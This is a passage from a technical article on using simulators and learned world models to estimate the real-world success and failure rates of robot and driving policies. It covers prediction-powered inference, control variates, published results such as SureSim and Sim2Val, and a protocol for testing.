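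A severity claim also depends on the model's errors staying about the same as conditions get harder. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates predicted by world models with those measured in a hand-built simulator, across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The baseline models overpredicted success most where success in the simulator was low. On the fitted line, a fall from 90% to 10% in the simulator would appear as a fall from 91% to 18%. That flattens the curve only a little, but the baselines' individual predictions were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, which could easily shift or hide a sharp drop. The paper's own model reduced this error to 7.1 points.

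Averaging over different kinds of change can hide such errors, so *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares simulated and real success separately for changes in vision, layout, language and behaviour.

A claim about how often an agent will fail is the hardest to support, because the simulated scores have to be accurate in value as well as in order, and the test conditions have to occur as often as they do in use. Small real-world tests can't establish the failure rate either. According to *Physical AI*, 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, or about one failure in six.

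### Why a search for failures gives no frequency

Rare-event simulation can turn failures into a failure rate because the tester knows how much the test oversamples each situation, as in the example of the pedestrian who steps into the road. The tester usually can't do this with a search that keeps adjusting a scene until the agent fails, because nobody knows how likely the search was to arrive at that scene. A thousand failures from such a search are compatible with a failure rate of one in ten or one in a million.

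The same reweighting works for real trials. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) note in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that robot engineers typically use the simulator to decide which real tests to oversample, then weight the real results. This keeps the model's mistakes out of the recorded outcomes, but a poor choice of tests can still make the estimate imprecise.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

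A tester can estimate the model's bias by running some trials twice, once in the model and once for real, from the same start. *Prediction-powered inference* adds the average difference between the two results to the average of a much larger number of simulated trials:

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated trials}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}},$$

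where f is a simulated result and Y a real one, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further trials, each run both in reality and in the model, it succeeds in 70% of the real runs and 58% of the simulated ones. The corrected estimate of its real success rate is 60% + (70% − 58%) = 72%.

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree. If d is the share of pairs that disagree, b the average difference and s the simulated success rate, then

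$$SE^2 = \frac{s(1-s)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}.$$

If 10 of the 50 pairs disagree, d is 0.20, b is 0.12 and the standard error is 0.063. The 50 real trials alone give a standard error of 0.065, so the 1,000 simulated trials barely reduce it.

*Control variates* are a closely related method that applies only part of the correction. The estimate becomes

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y + \beta\,(\bar f_{N} - \bar f_{n}),$$

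where the bars are averages over the real trials, the 1,000 simulated trials and the 50 simulated trials with a real partner. Setting β to 1 gives prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. The best value depends on how closely the paired results correlate. With 10 disagreements it is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 71% and a standard error of 0.053.

The next table varies the number of disagreements while keeping real success in the 50 pairs at 70%.

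| Pairs that disagree | Fully corrected estimate | Its standard error | Standard error with the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 | 72% | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| 10 of 50 | 72% | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| 6 of 50 | 72% | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| 4 of 50 | 68% | 0.041 | 0.037 |

If the model's predictions were unrelated to the real outcomes of individual trials, chance would produce about twenty-four disagreements. With that many, the full correction makes the estimate much worse than the real trials alone. A real success rate of 70% and a simulated rate of 58% require at least six disagreements, all of them real successes that the model predicted as failures. With only four disagreements of this kind, simulated success in the pairs would be 62%, and the corrected estimate would fall to 68%.

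Simulation therefore saves real trials only where its predictions match real outcomes case by case. A world model could match the real success rate exactly and still save no real trials, if it predicted successes and failures in the wrong cases. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, for example, the predicted success rates of six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates over 90 matched sessions. That is good evidence for ranking those policies, but a correlation between six averages doesn't show how many of the 540 individual predictions were right.

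Chance in the real environment also limits the savings. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time from every starting point and only chance determines which attempts fail, no simulator can predict the failures. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) proves a similar limit for training, where its correction can't reduce the variance below the part caused by the real environment's randomness.

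Mahboob and colleagues argue that a simulator can be useful even if it isn't faithful. They use a set of deliberately varied simulators to place bets on whether the next real result will be above or below the current average, then give more weight to the real trials on which the bets were larger. They prove that this weighted average beats a plain average only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces.

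### How many real trials this has saved

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm. Their method, SureSim, used a hand-built physics simulator rather than a learned world model. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. Reaching that width with real tests alone would have taken roughly 80 objects instead of 60.

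To make the pairs agree more often, they used the same random seed in both runs. They also averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions, because a shift of a few millimetres can change the outcome.

The next test used π0, a general-purpose robot policy, with objects placed in four positions, one of which was clearly harder than the others. Simulated and real results correlated at 0.59, and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. Without the hard position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator could predict which position was hard but not which object the robot would drop.

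In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to driving. Their simulator rebuilds recorded drives and can render new camera views when the car leaves its original path. With 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones, they estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections as precisely as they would have with 807 real drives.

They also tested a reinforcement learning policy that makes a four-legged robot walk at a requested speed. Its errors in simulation barely correlated with its errors in reality (0.07), and simulation saved almost nothing.

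| Test | Correlation within pairs | Paired trials | Real trials needed without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SureSim, tomato policy | 0.72 | 60 | over 80 |
| SureSim, π0, four positions | 0.59 | 60 | over 75 |
| SureSim, π0, three positions | −0.05 | 60 | 60 |
| Sim2Val, distance at intersections | 0.995 | 138 | 807 |
| Sim2Val, walking robot | 0.07 | 200 | 200 |

Luo and colleagues tried to improve the walking test by training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the requested speed. The correlation rose to 0.62, and they say they would have needed 38% more real tests if they had used real tests alone. But this figure leaves out the 50 pairs they used to train the network. With those included, they needed 195 pairs instead of 200.

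The driving result is impressive, but it concerns an average distance, and both members of each pair came from the same recorded drive under the same driving policy. Rare crashes would be much harder to predict case by case. Luo and colleagues also note that their method doesn't cover tail measures such as CVaR and assumes representative samples, whereas engineers often collect "interesting" drives. SureSim has a similar weakness. Its additional simulated objects came from an online collection, so the correction is valid only if those objects resemble the 120 real ones.

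With small samples, control variates can also produce confidence intervals that miss the true value more often than they should, as Badithela and colleagues found when they checked the method against a known answer. SureSim's intervals are valid for small samples, provided the sampling assumptions hold.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference in scenes reconstructed from images of the real workspace. None of these studies corrects scores from a video world model that generates future frames itself, but the calculation would be the same. *PiL-World* (2026) already collects suitable pairs of rollouts by running a frozen policy on the real robot and in the world model from the same starting observation and instruction.

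### Which world models agree with real outcomes

If savings depend on agreement, engineers need to know what produces it. Ma and colleagues' study of GigaWorld-1 is the largest attempt to find out. They built a benchmark, WMBench, from 2,989 robot trajectories in eight tasks and added videos from more than 100 teams in a public competition. The study's 324,000 rollouts are short segments, and a full episode takes 20 to 30 of them, so the total is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

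People scored each episode from 0 to 3. A video that predicted the right outcome got 3 if it looked realistic and 2 if it didn't. A video with the wrong outcome got 1 or 0. Ma and colleagues then checked which automatic measures of a video correlated with this score.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspective, light and overlap look three-dimensional | 0.86 |
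| The robot does what the instruction says | 0.84 |
| A written description matches that of the real video | 0.11 |
| A vision-language model finds the contact physically plausible | −0.11 |
| Pixel textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The values at the bottom are negative because a video in which nothing moves is perfectly stable but useless for testing. The high values at the top are harder to interpret. Realism is part of the human score, so some of the correlation between good pictures and "good evaluation" follows from how that score is defined.

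How the model receives the robot's actions and whether it has a memory of earlier frames both made a large difference. Ma and colleagues drew the planned gripper positions as an image aligned with the camera view and fed it in alongside the noisy video. The generated arm then followed the real path much better than when the actions entered through a separate attention layer (0.353 against 0.162 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A model that kept the first frame and a summary of earlier ones stayed much closer to the real recording after 40 seconds, while models without memory changed the viewpoint or lost track of objects.

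The evidence on training data is weaker. Adding general videos of physical events to the robot recordings raised the average score from 0.565 to 0.614. But the increase came from one measure, the stability of pixel textures, which Ma and colleagues had just found to be misleading. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612. Size alone didn't help much. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on robot and driving data scored higher than a general one with 22 billion.

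GigaWorld-1 combines these choices. Its reported advantage is 14.9% over the best general-purpose video model and 11.6% over the strongest competitor. Both figures are based on an average of six automatic video measures, not on agreement with real outcomes. The comparison with real success rates is more direct evidence, but it covers only four tasks and three competition entries.

Two smaller studies directly measure how well simulated success agrees with real success. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), training a world model with extra information about the physical state raised its average correlation with real success from 0.602 to 0.885 across four tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on recordings of a robot playing by itself and reached a correlation of 0.877, using 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. It also compared how the policies failed. Neither correlation measures how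 often simulated and real outcomes agree on individual trials.

### A test protocol

The order of these steps matters, because several of them lose their value once the tester has seen the results.

1. *Freeze the agent.* Fix its weights and everything around them. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often a robot receives commands, or how many past frames it sees, changes the system under test.

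2. *Fix the severity scale.* Choose the conditions, the size of drop that counts as sharp and the reference agent. Use units that exist outside the model where possible, such as centimetres or degrees.

3. *Measure repeat-run noise.* Run the agent twice from the same starts in the reference environment, as WorldFailBench does, to find out how much agreement is possible. Check the scorer too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* tested its automatic judge on 48 real episodes, half of them failures. Ma and colleagues' judge gave exactly the same score as people for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos.

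4. *Test.* Use the same starts for every agent and every severity, with several rollouts from each. For a frequency claim, draw the starts at random from the conditions expected in use, and keep any failures found by searching in a separate list.

5. *Recheck failures on fresh seeds*, as BasinLens does for model errors. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of failing in each of 1,000 conditions, and the tester runs each one five times. About nine conditions will show three or more failures by luck alone. Only the new runs should count towards the failure rate in a condition that the tester picked for its failures.

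6. *Reproduce a sample in the reference environment.* Draw it at random from the predicted failures and the predicted successes at every severity, and weight each group by its share of the simulated trials. Spread the real trials over several days and operators if possible, since trials that share a set-up may also share its faults.

7. *Report both kinds of error.* At each severity, give the share of predicted failures that didn't happen and the share of predicted successes that failed, with the number of trials behind them and the number of undecided rollouts. If these shares change with severity, correct each severity separately, because one correction for the whole test would distort the curve.
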